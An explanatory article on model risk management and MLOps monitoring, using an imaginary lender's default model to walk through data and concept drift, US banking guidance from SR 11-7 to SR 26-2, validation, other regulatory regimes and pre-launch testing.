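# Model risk management and monitoring as technical controls over deployed AI systems

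## What are model risk management and MLOps monitoring?

Model risk management (MRM) is the set of policies, reviews and records an organisation uses to limit model risk, which is the possibility of harm or loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. MRM developed mainly in banking. MLOps, a contraction of "machine learning" and "operations", is the practice of releasing, running, monitoring and updating machine-learning models, and it came out of software engineering. A large bank usually has both, so a single credit model has a validation file naming an independent reviewer and a dashboard that engineers check daily.

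A model here is any method that turns input data into an estimate, a score, a label or text. In machine learning, engineers fit the model to past data instead of writing its rules by hand. An AI system includes the model, its data feeds, its software, the decision rules and the people who act on its output. Most MRM and MLOps controls apply to the whole system, because a sound model can still lead to bad decisions if it is badly connected to the rest of the system.

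### One decision, from application to outcome

An imaginary lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. The input data for each application are the applicant's income, existing debts, past missed payments, and credit score from a credit bureau. From these, the model predicts the probability that the applicant will default, say 7%. Under the lender's decision rule, it refuses the loan if the prediction is at or above a threshold of 10% and grants it otherwise. The action is the letter sent to the applicant. Twelve months later, the lender learns whether the borrower defaulted and can score the prediction against this outcome, but it never gets an outcome for the applicants it refused.

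The threshold is a business judgement, although it looks like a technical setting. At a default probability of 10%, nine borrowers repay for each one who defaults, and the lender has decided that the income from those nine loans no longer covers the loss on the tenth.

Staff can also override the rule. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, lists three grounds for overrides in its guidance *Credit Scoring Models* (1997): bank policy, information the model lacks, and "gut feeling". The OCC says banks should count each kind separately and measure how those loans turn out.

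Twelve months is a fairly short wait for a borrower's creditworthiness to become apparent, which the OCC said normally takes up to 18 to 24 months. The OCC also noted that developers fit scoring models to applicants from two or three years before the model enters use. A lender therefore applies a relationship learned from one period to people in another, and finds out late whether it still holds.

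### How a system fails while every part of it works

The worst failures in an AI system can be silent, whereas ordinary software tends to fail visibly, with a page that does not load or a program that stops with an error message. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes systems that stay available and return technically valid responses while their predictions get worse. At the lender, a predicted default risk of 7% is a valid output whether seven or fourteen in a hundred such applicants go on to default. The software cannot check the prediction when it makes it, because nobody yet knows who will default.

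Bad input data is the simplest way for a model to fail silently. Suppose the firm that supplies income data switches from annual to monthly figures. An applicant who earns 36,000 a year now appears to earn 3,000, the model accepts the number, and the applicant is refused. The OCC's *Model Validation* (2000) warned banks that data inputs can contain major errors even when the rest of the model has none. It added that an otherwise sound validation (an independent review of whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie) may not reveal these errors.

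Correcting an error in a model's input can harm its predictions. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an input that was miscalibrated when engineers fitted the model, so the model adjusted to the error. If the team that owns the input later corrects it without telling anyone, predictions shift at once. The paper calls the general problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything" because a model mixes its inputs together, so a change in one can alter the effect of all the others.

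The other route is a change in the world, for which the usual word is drift. Write x for what the lender knows about an applicant and y for whether that applicant defaults. The overall pattern splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Data drift is a change in P(x), the mix of applicants. The term also covers a change in the mix of the model's scores. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the chance that an applicant with given characteristics will default.

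To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that in a normal month the lender accepts 8,500 applicants, of whom 6,500 have a true default probability of 2% and 2,000 have one of 8%, and that the model predicts both correctly. The lender should expect 130 + 160 = 290 defaults. An advertising campaign then causes data drift by drawing in weaker applicants, so that the 8,500 consist of 4,500 at 2% and 4,000 at 8%. Expected defaults rise by about two fifths, to 90 + 320 = 410, even though every predicted probability is still correct. The OCC described the same problem at banks that mailed out credit offers. Borrowers in each score range performed remarkably close to projection, but far more of the weaker ones took up the offer than the banks had planned for.

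In the case of concept drift, the original mix of applicants stays the same but the odds of repayment halve. The OCC used this example too, with a score of 200 that once meant 60 good accounts for every bad one and now means 30. This raises the default rate from 2% to 3.9% in the lender's first group and from 8% to 14.8% in its second. Expected defaults rise from 290 to about 551. The second group is now above the 10% line, so the lender is granting 2,000 loans a month that it would refuse under its own rule if the predictions were right. Yet the month's applications, scores and refusal rate look the same as last month's. Unless early missed payments reveal the problem, the lender will have made about 102,000 loans on these terms before the first of them are a year old.

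Both kinds of drift have happened to American lenders in the past few years. The US government paused payments on federal student loans in 2020, and missed payments stayed off credit reports until late 2024. When they reappeared in the first quarter of 2025, the reported delinquency rate on student loans rose from below 1% to nearly 8%, according to *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025), a Liberty Street Economics post by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. More than 2.2 million newly delinquent borrowers saw their credit scores fall by over 100 points. Those who started between 620 and 719, a range in which many would have qualified for new loans, lost 140 points on average. A reporting rule had changed an important input for any lender that uses bureau scores, within one quarter and without any action by the lender.

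The evidence for concept drift is less clear. In *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) found that the delinquent share of car loan balances among borrowers with subprime scores (below 620) rose from 12% in late 2019 to 15% in the third quarter of 2023. But pandemic relief had lifted many people's scores out of the subprime range, and when the Federal Reserve economists assigned every borrower their late-2019 score, the 2023 figure fell to about 10%. Much of the rise therefore came from a change in who had subprime scores, and Driscoll and colleagues caution against reading it on its own as a sign of worsening credit. Some of the deterioration does seem to be real and lasting, since the Federal Reserve (2025) found that recent car loans, grouped by when lenders made them, were still going delinquent more often than pre-pandemic ones. Whatever the cause,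 a model fitted to 2019 data would have had the wrong default rate for a score of 600, because the link between score and outcome had changed.

### Where the two practices came from

Bank supervisors came to the subject through examinations. By 1997, when credit scoring was more than fifty years old, OCC examiners kept finding banks that used scoring models on products or regions the models were not developed for, that overrode the scores too often, or whose staff could not tell whether a model still worked. The OCC told banks to produce two types of reports. Front-end reports compare current applicants with the population used to develop the model, and are available almost immediately. Back-end reports track how the loans perform, so they take longer. The two types correspond closely to monitoring for data drift and concept drift.

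Three years later, in a new bulletin, the OCC used the term "model risk" for a wider problem. The OCC had seen decision makers rely on erroneous price or exposure estimates, or read too much into correct ones, with serious consequences for their banks. It called for independent review of a model's logic, comparison with other models, and comparison of predictions with later events. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced the bulletin with joint guidance on model risk management. As the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains, the US banking agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026 with a text that does not cover generative or agentic AI.

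MLOps has a separate origin. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, traces it to DevOps, in which the people who write software and the people who run it share automated tests and monitoring. Software companies were converging on DevOps by 2008. Sculley and colleagues (2015), all engineers at Google, explained why machine learning needed more than this. They borrowed the idea of technical debt, the extra work created later by shortcuts taken to ship software quickly, and argued that machine-learning systems accumulate a good deal of it unnoticed. A mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest moving data in and out. Tests of individual components, and even of the whole system, cannot show that it still works as intended once the world has changed, so they called for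 live monitoring with automated responses.

One check that Sculley and colleagues proposed is to compare the average prediction with the average outcome. The lender's model passes if it predicts that 3.4% of borrowers will default and 3.4% do. They found the check surprisingly useful but acknowledged that it is weak, because a model that gave every borrower the same average figure would also pass, even though its predictions would not separate risky borrowers from safe ones.

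### The six steps of monitoring

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six steps. Applied to the lender, with the division of labour that they found across their sources, the steps look like this:

| Step | At the lender | People or software |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Choose what to watch, the reference data to compare it with, and the limits that count as trouble | Mostly people, with some software help in setting baselines and limits |
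| Observe | Record each application, score and decision, and later the outcome | Software that people have set up |
| Detect | Compare this month's 10,000 applications with the reference data | Mostly software |
| Notify | Alert the credit-risk team, or update a dashboard | Software sends alerts; a person has to look at the dashboard |
| Analyse | Find out whether the cause is a broken feed, a campaign or a change in borrowers | Mostly people |
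| Respond | Block outputs, mend the feed, move the threshold or refit the model | Software blocks outputs; refitting may or may not involve a person |

Reference data are usually the training data, or data from a period in which the organisation has confirmed that the model worked. The choice matters because a lender that used 2021 as its reference, when relief programmes were holding delinquencies down, would see signs of trouble even in a normal year.

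When a statistical test raises an alarm at the detection step, it can show that this month's applicants differ from last year's, but finding out why, and whether anyone is worse off, takes further inquiry. Shifts in input data are among the things most often monitored in the 94 sources, while Naveed and colleagues found only two sources that monitor concept drift. The delay in learning outcomes probably explains much of that gap. The gap is a problem because, in the lender's numbers, concept drift did more harm than the shift in inputs and left no trace in the applications.

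Monitoring is one of four controls along the path of a decision. Before the system goes live, the lender tests the model on past applications whose outcomes it already has. Once the system is live, monitoring tracks inputs and scores as they arrive, and outcomes once they are known. An output check, or guardrail, can block, change or divert a decision after the model has scored an application but before the letter goes out. Sculley and colleagues suggest limiting how many times a system may take a given action before a person has to check; for example, the lender might hold all letters on any day when refusals exceed twice the usual number. An audit comes afterwards and covers the whole path. Someone who did not build the system examines it, or the controls around it, against stated criteria.

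### Behaving as designed

Each of these controls compares the system with something a person has chosen: an error limit, reference data, a rule about outputs, or a list of audit criteria. These choices, together with the target, the population, the threshold and the permitted uses, make up the specification, which is what the organisation designed the system to do. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise describes testing as evaluating whether a model "performs as intended", and Rao and colleagues define functionality monitoring by the question "Does the system continue to work as intended?"

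What a pass means depends on the specification. In the concept-drift example, the odds halved for everyone, so the model still ranked applicants correctly. The OCC observed that developers often consider a model valid as long as it continues to rank risk. The lender's model passes by that standard, despite 551 defaults instead of the expected 290. It would fail if the specification also required predicted and actual default rates to agree.

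A better requirement would close that gap, but other gaps may be harder to close. The lender's specification makes default within twelve months the outcome to predict and 10% the point of refusal. Meeting both requirements exactly doesn't establish that either is a fair or sensible basis for turning a person down. A speaker at a 2006 OCC workshop distinguished verifying that a model is "operating as planned" from monitoring for evidence that contradicts the model. If the system passes every control, the lender has good grounds to say that it behaves as designed.

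## What does model risk management ask of an organisation?

In model risk management, an organisation routinely lists its models, ranks them by how much depends on each, and documents what each is for and where it stops being reliable. Independent reviewers then validate the models, staff monitor them in use, and the organisation acts on the findings. A lender, for example, can show that its model behaves as designed only if it has written the design down and someone other than the developers has checked it.

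The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, was the standard account of this routine in American banking for fifteen years. On 17 April 2026 those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with a much shorter text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. Both describe much the same steps, but SR 11-7 explains in more detail how to carry them out, so it is still useful for seeing what the work involves.

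### Listing the models

A bank first has to decide what counts as a model. The definition the Federal Reserve and the other agencies adopted in 2026 covers any "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and fixed rules that are not based on such theories. The 2011 definition did not require complexity and also covered methods based on mathematical theories.

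The lender's default model clearly qualifies as a model, but a spreadsheet that divides annual income by twelve does not, even though a mistake in it could also get people refused. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC treated the data going into a model as part of the model, and warned that spreadsheets built by users were particularly prone to model risk. Poor inputs still count as a source of risk under the new guidance, so a careful validator would probably check the income figures anyway, but the lender does not have to list the spreadsheet as a model. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (Charles River Associates, 2026) suggests that the definition may also exclude k-means clustering, a common machine-learning technique that sorts customers into groups by similarity.

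The resulting list is the model inventory. An entry for the lender's model, with invented details under the headings that SR 11-7 recommended, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Predict default within twelve months on personal loans |
| Restrictions | Not for business loans or credit cards |
| Inputs | Income, existing debts, missed payments, credit bureau score (itself the output of a model) |
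| Output and use | Probability of default; refuse at 10% or above |
| Condition | Working within limits; last updated March 2026 |
| Exceptions to policy | None |
| People | Named owner, developer and validator |
| Validation | Completed April 2026; next due April 2027 |

Under SR 26-2, which has no such list of fields, a bank needs only enough information to understand the risks of its models, individually and together. Risks that models share are easy to miss without an inventory. Suppose the lender has one model for approving loans, another for setting credit limits and a third for estimating loss reserves, and all three use the bureau score. When student loan delinquencies returned to credit reports in early 2025, all three would have shifted in the same quarter. The lender would have seen the shared input in an inventory but might have missed it in three separate validation files.

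### Ranking them by materiality

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies give banks a way to rank their models, because no bank can examine every model with equal care. A model's inherent risk comes from its assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. Its exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on its output, and the bank can measure this by, for example, the size of the portfolio. Assessing the model's purpose takes judgement, and the agencies generally see more risk in a model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk. Exposure and purpose together determine the model's materiality, and the bank then considers inherent risk in light of that materiality.

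If the lender's 102,000 loans a year average $10,000, the default model affects about $1 billion of lending annually. The lender also uses it to manage its main financial risk, so the model is highly material despite having only four inputs. A far more complicated model used to choose which customers receive a newsletter has higher inherent risk but almost no materiality. The lender could reasonably do no more than list that model, monitor its performance and note what would make it material, such as the marketing team using it to decide who gets a loan offer.

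The agencies provide no formula and no cut-offs, and CRA expects that many banks will find it hard work to quantify exposure.

Portfolio size also measures the stakes for the bank, which can be very different from the stakes for the customer. Suppose the lender makes 300 emergency loans a month, each for $500. These come to $1.8 million a year, less than 0.2% of its main lending, so the model that decides them would rank low. A wrong refusal could still leave someone unable to repair the car they drive to work. The 2026 definition of model risk has a similar focus on the bank's finances. It refers to "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 definition referred to adverse consequences in general and gave damage to a bank's reputation as an example. CRA points out that unfair lending can bring legal penalties, which are financial, and advises banks to weigh non-financial consequences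 as well. Without that advice, harm to applicants would affect a model's rank only to the extent that it cost the lender money.

### Writing down the purpose and the limits

Under both versions of the guidance, model development begins with a clear statement of purpose. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC said that documentation should allow someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its most important assumptions. They recognised that developers who know a model well may not see the value of writing this down, and told banks to give them incentives to do it.

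The lender's document would record that the lender fitted the model to people who received loans two or three years ago, that it has no outcomes for anyone it refused, and that it assumes a bureau score of 650 still indicates the same risk as it did then. These limitations matter when someone wants to use the model for a new purpose. The lender's credit card team, for example, might want to use it to set spending limits. But the model predicts default on a loan of fixed size, and a higher spending limit may itself make a customer more likely to default. The agencies warned in both 2011 and 2026 that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. Under SR 26-2, good practice is to analyse the new use and review the existing controls before extending the model to cards.

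### Validating independently

Validation depends on what the Federal Reserve and OCC call effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise to judge a model, the independence to be objective and the standing to get it changed. A statistician who reports to the head of lending may understand the model but keep quiet about its faults. An outside consultant may be independent but unable to delay a launch. To judge whether reviewers have influence, the agencies suggested looking in a bank's record for cases in which validation led to a change in a model or its use.

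A model's users are a poor substitute for a validator. In 2011 the two agencies observed that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. In the concept-drift example, the lender's sales team would have seen the usual 8,500 loans go out each month and had no reason to complain.

SR 11-7 (2011) described in some detail how to keep validators independent, including separate reporting lines, pay tied to the quality of their reviews and explicit authority to challenge developers. Under SR 26-2 (2026), the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on the bank's organisational structure. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, treats this as a notable shift away from independence. The change in principle is smaller than that suggests, because SR 11-7 already judged independence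 by "actions and outcomes" and SR 26-2 still expects enough independence for objectivity. But validators under pressure to approve a model quickly now have fewer specific protections to cite.

Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent business need prevents that, the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or watching it more closely. The three parts of validation are conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

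To assess conceptual soundness, the validator examines the model's design, including its assumptions, its data and the judgements behind it. At the lender, the validator could start with the choice to predict default within twelve months. Creditworthiness can take longer than that to show, so the model may approve people who pay for a year and then stop. The validator should also ask how a model fitted only to borrowers the lender accepted can judge applicants unlike any of them. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggest comparing the model with others or using interpretability measures, which indicate how a model arrives at its outputs.

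Of the three parts, this one comes closest to a test of whether the design is right, but the validator judges the design against the model's purpose and business use. A validator may find that twelve months is too short a period for predicting losses. Under the guidance, the validator's job does not include deciding whether a 10% chance of default is a good enough reason to refuse someone a loan.

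Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened, using tests that range from simple counts to formal statistics. The bank sets limits beforehand on how far the two may diverge. If the lender expects 290 defaults from a month's loans and has decided to investigate anything above 330, 551 defaults would clearly exceed the limit. However, the full count takes a year to arrive. For models that forecast far ahead, SR 11-7 therefore called for early-warning measures that start soon after launch, alongside the full comparison.

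Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC included staff overrides in this monitoring. They wrote that a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, often means the model needs revision. For example, if a lender's staff approve some applicants whom the model would refuse, and those borrowers default less often than predicted, the staff are probably considering something that the model leaves out. SR 26-2 omits the passage on overrides. It also drops the instruction to review every model at least once a year and leaves the frequency to the bank.

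### Acting on the findings

When a model's performance falls too far from expectations, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggest adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. They also mention overlays, which are corrections a bank applies to a model's output. In the concept-drift example, the lender could use an overlay that doubles the odds of default in every prediction. Predictions for the riskier group of borrowers would then exceed the 10% threshold, so the lender would stop making the 2,000 loans a month that broke its rule.

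The lender could easily get this quick fix wrong. SR 11-7 called for an independent review of any such adjustment. It also told banks to test the original and adjusted models side by side against actual outcomes, and to expect further changes if the new version did no better. In the meantime, risk-control staff were to have the authority to restrict the model's use. Internal auditors check whether the whole process is rigorous, and in both texts they generally do not repeat the validators' work.

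### Models bought from vendors

The bureau score in the lender's model comes from a company that may not disclose its code, data or methods. Under the 2026 guidance, the lender should still understand the vendor model's design, development data and performance, and should monitor whether it remains accurate and suitable. CRA considers this more demanding than before, and worries about small banks that have little leverage over a large supplier.

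SR 26-2 does not appear to set stricter requirements for vendor products than the Federal Reserve and OCC set in 2011. The 2011 guidance told banks to require evidence from vendors about a product's design, test results and limitations, and to monitor its performance using the bank's own outcomes. If a vendor withheld its code, the bank could vary the inputs to see how the output changed, or compare the product with another model. Banks were also expected to have a contingency plan in case the product became unavailable. SR 26-2 is less specific on most of these points and does not mention a contingency plan.

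### Why the agencies changed the guidance, and what critics object to

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick puts the earlier threshold at $1 billion, although the 2011 text gave no figure and told banks to scale the work to their size and use of models. The imaginary lender, which makes about $1 billion of new loans a year, would almost certainly be below the new threshold. The guidance might still apply to it, because the agencies make an exception for smaller banks with many models, complex models or unusual activities, and this lender bases nearly every decision on a model.

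A larger change is that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a footnote, the agencies can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly narrower, and states only that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. In practice, an examiner could not fault a bank just for skipping a validation, but could if the unvalidated model had led the bank into dangerous lending.

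The case for the change rests largely on how examiners had used the old guidance, SR 11-7. According to the law firm Davis Polk, they had long treated it as if it had the force of law. Orrick adds that supervisors had applied it more prescriptively than its writers intended, especially at community banks. Its legal status was also in doubt. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Agencies must submit such rules to Congress before they take effect, and the Federal Reserve had not submitted it.

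These are good reasons to say plainly that guidance is not law, but weaker reasons to cut the detail, which the agencies could have kept as advice. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, makes the separate argument that the old guidance addressed the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance also recognises the risk of not using models. A slow validation can indeed leave a bank relying on an older, less accurate model for months.

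Most of the criticism concerns AI. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions in several steps, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to govern them through their general risk management. Other machine-learning models, including the lender's, remain covered. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that the old framework fitted large language models badly but objects to removing it without a replacement. It recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how far losses would coincide under stress, and that those models received too little independent challenge.

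The exclusion removed more protection for some uses than for others. SR 11-7 covered only methods with quantitative output, so a language model that drafts letters to applicants was probably never a "model" under its definition, though the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted "a rigorous control process" for such tools too. A language model that reads an application and returns a probability of default would have been covered but no longer is. The boundary is hard to draw because agentic systems often contain traditional models, as CRA notes.

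Supervisors have been filling the gap since April. The three agencies announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, and by June examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state agencies published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. Those agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In November the OCC (2026) followed with a framework for examining generative and agentic systems. The weaker enforcement has also drawn political opposition. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, arguing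 that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

### How other regimes differ

SR 11-7 became the template for model risk supervision in much of the world, according to CRA, but the regimes have since diverged. The table also includes two regimes that developed outside bank supervision, the EU's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for medical devices.

| Regime | Whom it covers | Legal force | Dates |
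|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Guidance without enforceable standards | In effect since 17 April 2026 |
| UK: SS1/23 | Banks, building societies and some investment firms with permission to calculate capital using their own models | Supervisory expectations | In effect since 17 May 2024; amended 23 April 2026 |
| Canada: Guideline E-23 | Federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers | Supervisory guideline | Takes effect 1 May 2027 |
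| EU: AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and users of certain AI systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness | Binding law | Originally due 2 August 2026; 2 December 2027 under a provisional agreement |
| US: FDA change control plans | Makers of medical devices that use AI | Optional for the maker, with a basis in statute | Statute from December 2022; final guidance from December 2024 |

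The UK is distinctive in demanding personal accountability. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects each firm to make a named senior manager responsible for its whole model risk framework. Under the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), firms also report to their audit committee on how well they manage model risk in financial reporting. The expectations apply to models "regardless of technology" and, unlike their American counterpart, do not exclude generative AI.

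The British approach to overlays is stricter too. Firms have to document how they calculate each adjustment and what would lead them to reduce or remove it, as Lagan explains in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, an article for the accountancy firm Grant Thornton. If the lender were a British bank within the scope of SS1/23 and doubled its default odds year after year, the PRA would expect it to ask whether the model's design was at fault.

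Six days after the American agencies loosened their guidance, the PRA extended the use of its own. Firms covered by SS1/23 now also use it to assess their stress-testing models, which estimate losses in a severe downturn. Lagan calls this a tightening, while the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) presents it as the removal of a duplicate requirement. The same document clarifies that a firm can get permission to use its own capital models before it meets SS1/23, and then has twelve months to comply.

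Canada's Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has an unusual definition of a model. By CRA's account, it covers essentially any algorithm that turns data into an output, including machine learning that nobody can readily interpret. On that reading, the lender's inventory would have to include fixed rules and simple tools that American banks may now leave out of theirs.

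The EU AI Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights and, unlike the three banking regimes, is built around duties to the public. It classes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, and companies generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. The system must be appropriately accurate, and the supplier must declare its level of accuracy in the instructions for use. The supplier must also carry out post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing performance data for as long as the system is in use, and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days.

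On 7 May 2026, the EU's governments and Parliament provisionally agreed to postpone these duties. In July, CRA reported that the agreement still needed formal adoption, expected before August. Without formal adoption, the original date of 2 August 2026 stands.

The FDA's change control plans cover how to update a model after approval, which the other regimes mostly leave to the organisation. A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission to the FDA, which is awkward for software that could improve every few months. A maker can instead describe the planned changes in its original submission, along with the methods for making and testing them and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without further permission. For example, the maker of software that reads chest scans might plan to refit it on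 images from new types of scanner, provided it still detects 95% of tumours in a fixed test set. If the refitted version detects only 93%, the plan does not cover its release.

A lender under the same system would need a regulator to approve its refitting method and pass mark before the drift began. Under SR 26-2, it can choose both on its own, even after seeing the results.

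## What is tested before a model is allowed to affect decisions?

Before a new model decides any applications, a validator runs it on past cases and compares its outputs with what happened. This output testing follows the review of the model's design, or conceptual soundness. A pass means more if the bank set the pass marks before testing. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) treats acceptance limits as risk decisions that an organisation must make before it examines any test results.

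Suppose the lender has built a replacement for its default model and wants to launch it in January 2027.

### Checking the data

The validator starts with the data, because a fault there would spoil every later test. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a checklist from Google, recommends describing the expected inputs in a schema that software can check. For example, an adult's height should be between one and ten feet. The lender's schema might require annual incomes to be between 5,000 and 1,000,000, and the median in each month's data to be between 30,000 and 45,000. If the firm that supplies income data switched to monthly figures, someone earning 120,000 a year would appear to earn 10,000, which is within the permitted range. But the median would drop to about 3,000, so the data would fail the median check.

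The live system also has to calculate each input in the same way as the code that prepared the training data. Engineers often write the two separately, which introduces small differences. For example, the training code might leave a missing income blank while the live code records it as zero, so the model would treat an applicant whose income is missing as having no income. Breck and colleagues suggest saving a sample of live inputs and checking that the training code produces identical values. They interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that such mismatches had caused problems for many of them, yet few tested for them.

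### Testing on loans the model has not seen

A model can match its training data closely and still predict badly because it has fitted chance patterns in that data. For an out-of-sample test, a lender might set aside a random fifth of its past loans before fitting the model, then test the model only on those loans. For an out-of-time test, it uses loans from a later period than the training data. The Federal Reserve and OCC mention both tests in their 2026 guidance. The out-of-time test is closer to real use, because every new applicant arrives after the training data ends.

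A model launched in January 2027 can learn only from loans made by the end of 2025, because later ones do not yet have twelve-month outcomes. Its first applicants therefore apply about a year after the newest loans in its training data were made. To reproduce that gap, the validator could fit the model to loans made up to October 2024 and test it on the 8,500 loans made in November 2025. Testing on loans from November 2024 would be easier than the real task, because those loans were made right after the training loans.

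Developers also have to avoid using test results to fit the model. If they try forty versions of the model on the November loans and keep the best one, they have partly fitted the model to those loans. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, states that "assessment information must not feed back into learning."

### Ranking borrowers and getting the probabilities right

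Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is how well a model separates borrowers who default from those who repay. The usual measure is the AUC, or "area under the curve". If every borrower who defaulted is paired with every borrower who repaid, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gave the defaulter the higher risk, with ties counting as half. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

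Calibration is how well predicted probabilities match actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 8% of borrowers with a predicted default risk of 8% go on to default.

The table compares three imaginary models on the 8,500 test loans.

| | 6,500 safer borrowers | 2,000 riskier borrowers | Total defaults | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 2% defaulted | 8% defaulted | 290 | |
| Model A | Predicts 2% | Predicts 8% | Predicts 290 | 0.66 |
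| Model B | Predicts 1% | Predicts 4% | Predicts 145 | 0.66 |
| Model C | Predicts 3.4% | Predicts 3.4% | Predicts 290 | 0.50 |

Model B ranks borrowers as well as Model A, but its probabilities are half what they should be. If it made the same error on an applicant with a true risk of 15%, it would predict 7.5%, and the lender would grant a loan that it should refuse under its 10% rule. Model C gets the total right but is useless for choosing between applicants. A validator needs to measure both ranking and calibration to tell the three models apart.

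Model B's pattern also occurs in real lending data. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, fitted models to loans that the American online lender LendingClub made in 2013 and tested them on its 2016 loans. The models still ranked loans by risk about as well as before. Logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, had an AUC of 0.64 on held-back 2013 loans and 0.65 on the 2016 loans. But the default rate in the data had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the models' predicted probabilities were off by an average of 7 to 8 percentage points. Applying a single correction to every prediction removed 64% to 93% of that error, but this required knowing the 2016 default rate. Shoeibi and colleagues could not establish why the rate had changed. The data included only loans with a settled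 outcome, so part of the rise may reflect which loans had settled.

The default rate can also fall between periods. *CredWise* (2026), which describes a credit-risk system tested on LendingClub data, reports rates of 19.7% in its training period, 23.1% in 2017 and 15.8% in 2018.

Validators have no standard discount they can apply to an out-of-sample score to allow for the passage of time. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUC of a logistic model developed on 2017–2019 data at the Danish lender Nykredit fell only from 0.890 to 0.882 on data from 2021 to 2024. By contrast, *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.46, no better than chance, when a model was tested on a later 14-day period. The model predicted which new tokens on the cryptocurrency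 platform Pump.fun would "graduate" to wider trading. The gap can vary even for one task. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of models that predict clicks on advertisements, found that random test sets overstated the AUC by about 0.014 at one starting date and by almost nothing at another.

### Comparing it with a simpler model

The validator then compares the new model with a challenger, an alternative model tested on the same cases. Breck and colleagues recommend a very simple one, such as a linear model with few inputs. If the new model does not beat the simple one, either something is broken or the extra complexity is not worth it. For the lender, the challenger might use the credit bureau score alone.

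At Nykredit, Brunholm and colleagues compared a logistic model that used three variables with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, using 50 variables. On the later data, XGBoost scored 0.885 against 0.882, which means it ordered about 29 more pairs correctly out of every 10,000. A bank might reasonably decide that this does not justify a model that is harder to explain and check. Better data raised the score more than a more complex method did. A version of the logistic model that used daily account balances instead of monthly figures scored 0.890. It clearly beat the standard version, but its lead over XGBoost could have been chance.

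The comparison should also use data from after the training period, because a random test set can favour the wrong model. In *TabReD* (2024), which tested models on industrial data, XGBoost's lead over other methods shrank when the test cases came from a later period. The ranking reversed in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026), a study of a Canadian coast guard ship. The tree-based models lost far more accuracy than the other models when they were tested on a period they had not been trained on.

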